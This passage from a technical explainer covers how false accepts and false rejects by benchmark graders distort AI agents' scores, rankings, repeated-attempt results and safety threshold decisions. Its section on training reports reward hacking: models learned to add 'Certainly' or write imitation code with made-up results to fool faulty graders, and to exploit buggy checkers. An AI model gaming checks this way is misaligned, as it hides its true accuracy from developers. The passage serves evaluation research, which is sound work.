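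Applying the stronger tests reversed 8 of the 18 pairs of agents with neighboring ranks that hadn't been exactly tied. Removing the same share of passes at random also reversed about eight. The reversals are therefore evidence that the benchmark can't order neighbors, not that the new order is right. The stronger tests did help identify a leading group. Before they were applied, 23 of the 30 agents were statistically tied with the leader, and afterwards only five were. Dong, Zhan and Hu recommend reporting such tiers instead of individual ranks.

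### Correcting a score

Anyone who knows a and b can solve the basic relation for p:

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b).

*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) gives this adjustment for medicine, where the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who are ill. If a checker passes 5% of failed attempts (a) and fails 10% of successful ones (b), a pass rate of 60% becomes 0.55/0.85, or 64.7%.

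In practice, someone has to estimate a and b from runs that people have marked, and this adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues adapt the method to model judges, though the algebra is the same for any pass-or-fail grader. The approximate variance of the corrected score is

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × a(1 − a)/m₀ + p² × b(1 − b)/m₁] / (1 − a − b)²,

where n is the number of runs behind the pass rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct runs that people marked. The interval they recommend also includes an adjustment for small samples, omitted here.

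Suppose a grader passes 300 of an agent's 500 runs. People mark another 120 runs and find 80 correct and 40 wrong. The grader had failed eight of the correct runs and passed two of the wrong ones. The raw score is 60%, with a 95% margin of error of 4.3 points. Correcting for the grader's error rates raises the score to 64.7% and the margin to 7.6 points. Even with unlimited graded runs, the margin would be 5.7 points, because the error rates would still be estimated from only 120 marked runs.

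The correction is barely worth the effort in this example, since the human-marked runs alone give a success rate of 80/120, or 66.7%, with a margin of error of 8.4 points. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches for seven model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' replies. None of the judges was accurate enough for the correction to improve on human marks alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. The correction is most useful when the grader is accurate and can score many more runs than people can mark.

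Another method starts from the human marks and uses the grader only to adjust them. In the example, the grader passed 74 of the 120 marked runs, or 61.7%, compared with 60% of the larger set. The marked runs were apparently a little easier than the rest, so the estimate falls from 66.7% to 65.0%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares Rogan and Gladen's formula with more refined versions of this method, which generally make better use of the same marks. Lee and colleagues show that methods that adjust the human marks become biased if the agent's true success rate differs between the marked runs and the scored ones, while Rogan and Gladen's formula doesn't, as long as a and b stay the same.

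Published studies are starting to use the correction. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism. The judge recognized 87.1% of true matches and wrongly reported a match for 3.2% of non-matching pairs. At those error rates, a raw match rate of 5% falls to about 2% after correction, while a raw rate of 20% hardly changes because the missed matches and false matches nearly cancel out. The study reports both raw and corrected rates, so readers can see how much the adjustment changes each result.

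### When the correction fails

If a + b = 1, the grader passes correct and wrong outcomes equally often, so the pass rate doesn't depend on p and the formula divides by zero. When a + b is close to 1, small errors in estimating a and b cause large errors in the corrected score. For example, if 1 − a − b = 0.1, overestimating a by two percentage points lowers the numerator by two points, and that change alone lowers the corrected score by 20 points.

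The formula can also give impossible results. If a = 5% and b = 10%, an agent that scores 3% gets a corrected success rate of −2.4%. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) says that negative estimates are common, and that users often treat the error rates as exact, which makes their intervals too narrow.

A score also can't be corrected for grading errors if the grader never gives one of its two verdicts. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model judge that looked for faults in a company's transaction agents. It reported none in one batch of conversations, although its recall on known fault patterns was about 20%. Reweighting zero reports can't show how many faults there were. The study also warns against mixing units. Its recall figure counted fault patterns, so it couldn't properly correct a score that counted turns of conversation.

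For leaderboards, the most serious mistake is applying one pair of error rates to every agent. When a + b is below 1, a shared correction multiplies every gap between agents by the same positive factor, so it cannot fix a wrong ranking. If an evaluator assumes b = 10% for both agents A and B, A's score is corrected from 59.5% to 66.1% and B's from 61.75% to 68.6%, which widens B's false lead from 2.25 to 2.5 points.

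Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam for language models. For one judge, 1 − a − b was 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3 12B. Using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the less accurate model was better. On the mathematics questions, the judge's values were closer, at 0.52 and 0.40.

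This limits the advantage that Lee and colleagues claim for the formula. An evaluator can reuse old error rates when an agent's success rate changes, but not when the grader treats its outputs differently. Checking for such a difference requires marking some runs from each agent, which uses up much of the labor that a shared correction was supposed to save. Fiedler recommends publishing 1 − a − b for each model, with an interval.

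### Repeated attempts

Many benchmarks also report whether an agent passes a task at least once in several attempts. If the grader passes 5% of wrong outcomes at random, an agent that can't do the task still passes within 20 attempts with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Other benchmarks, such as τ-bench, count a task only if the agent passes every time. If the grader rejects 5% of correct outcomes at random, an agent that always does the task correctly has the same 64% chance of losing credit over 20 attempts.

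Real checker bugs are less random, because code usually gives the same verdict on the same outcome. If 5% of checkers accept anything and the rest are perfect, the share of unsolved tasks that pass is 5% after one attempt and still 5% after 20. False rejects are also concentrated in particular tasks. Most of those that Yin and colleagues recorded came from checkers that rejected everything, so retrying those tasks doesn't help.

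Many bugs fall between these two cases. A checker that reads only column C always passes a particular kind of wrong workbook, but an agent may need several attempts to produce one. The risk of a false pass then grows with the number of attempts, though more slowly than it would if the attempts were independent.

Agents' successes and judges' mistakes also tend to concentrate on particular problems and answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes a small Llama model that solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten tries, but it solved only 61% because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. On a related set, a third of wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight model judges, so a second judge often repeated the first one's mistake.

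False accepts also limit an agent that keeps trying until a solution passes a checker and then submits that solution. Suppose each try is independent and has a p = 5% chance of being correct, and the checker has a false-accept rate of a = 5% and a false-reject rate of b = 10%. Each try then has a 4.5% chance of being correct and passing, and a 4.75% chance of being wrong and passing. Within 20 tries, the agent finds a passing solution in 86% of runs, but submits a correct one in only 42% of runs. A benchmark that grades with the same checker would give the agent a score of 86%.

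More tries cannot raise the true figure above the share of passing solutions that are correct,

p(1 − b) / q,

which is 49% here. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this limit on two sets of short programming problems. They used the original unit tests as the agent's checker and a much larger set of tests to decide which solutions were really correct. A greater share of the weaker models' passing solutions were wrong. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. When the researchers also assigned a cost to submitting a wrong solution, the best number of tries was often below ten. For some weak models it was zero.

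The models are old, but the limit follows from arithmetic and applies to any agent whose checker accepts some wrong work. Iyengar later found that the false-accept rate a rises with ability, so tests are more likely to pass a stronger model's wrong answers. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because stronger models also make fewer mistakes, and fewer of their passing solutions are wrong. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that a false-accept rate measured on weak agents applies to strong ones.

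### Training on faulty verdicts

Developers also use graders to train agents. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a task several times, a grader marks each attempt, and training makes the behavior that passed more likely. Grading errors change the expected reward in the same way as the pass rate. Training compares attempts at the same task, so the constant a cancels out and the useful signal is multiplied by 1 − a − b.

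Random errors mainly slow learning. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that learning continues while 1 − a − b is positive, and Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, report that it stops at zero and reverses below it. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model on programming problems with up to 20% noise in the rewards. Its average score stayed within about one point of the score from training with clean rewards, though their intervals allow for larger losses. Tolerance varies between models. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which one model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with 40% of questions misgraded, against 75.9% without errors, while another model collapsed with 30% misgraded.

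*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) takes the opposite view, partly because it studies different errors. It argues that noise in practice is often systematic, and its main experiments replace reference answers with a model's wrong answers. A model can learn systematic errors, unlike random ones.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared several kinds of grading error by deliberately introducing them into a grader for arithmetic problems. When the grader rejected correct answers in a common format, the model learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect grader. When the grader accepted any reply containing "Certainly", the model's true accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%. When it accepted any reply containing "python", the model learned to write imitation code with made-up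 results, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with the correct grader.

The initial false-accept rate did not predict these outcomes, because training changed it. A developer who watches only the pass rate could mistake a rise in false accepts for progress. If the false-accept rate rises from 5% to 60% while true success stays at 30%, the pass rate climbs from 33.5% to 72%.

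After reviewing 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs. This usually makes false accepts more dangerous than false rejects. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) notes that wrongly rejecting good work can slow learning but doesn't reward failure. It also compares graders with similar overall accuracy but different numbers of false rejects, and recommends reporting false accepts and false rejects separately.

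Developers can repair graders during training as well as before it. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) let the model keep the reward when it exploited a faulty checker, so that it gained nothing by hiding the exploit. They then fixed the checker for later attempts. In 20 experiments, this reduced exploitation from 36.9% to 0.06%. The share of new tasks the model solved within eight attempts rose from 21.7% to 46.7%.

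### When decisions depend on the score

Kirgis and colleagues point out that benchmark scores influence decisions about release, funding and deployment, and that OpenAI uses them in safety decisions under the Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks. Which kind of grading error is more harmful depends on the decision.

Tests for dangerous abilities are most vulnerable to false rejects. Suppose a developer adds safeguards once a model completes 50% of a set of hazardous tasks. A model with a true success rate of 55% scores 46.75% if the grader rejects 15% of its correct work, so the developer releases it without the safeguards. Kirgis and colleagues list a real error of about this size, in which a scoring bug in METR's HCAST task set led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

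False accepts are the greater problem when a company is deciding whether to rely on an agent. Suppose the company will let an agent issue refunds without supervision if it passes 95% of tests. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time meets that standard if the grader misses half of its mistakes. The score is only five points too high, but the agent will issue twice as many wrong refunds as the company expects.

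An evaluator can also adjust the threshold instead of the score. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this for tests of whether a model's failure rate is below a safety limit. If the limit is 2%, and a judge flags 90% of true failures and 3% of acceptable replies, then a model exactly at the limit would have

3% + (90% − 3%) × 2% = 4.7%

of its replies flagged. The developer should therefore require a flagged rate convincingly below 4.7%, allowing for uncertainty in the judge's error rates as well as in the sample. Using the unadjusted 2% would fail even a perfectly safe model, since the judge would flag 3% of its replies.

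When the error rates are uncertain, the developer can calculate the lowest and highest plausible true scores. If the pass rate is 60%, a is at most 5% and b is at most 10%, true success is between 57.9% and 66.7%, before allowing for sampling error. If the decision would be the same at both ends, further work on the grader won't change it. If the safeguards apply from 65%, the developer should mark more runs by hand before relying on the score, or add the safeguards anyway.
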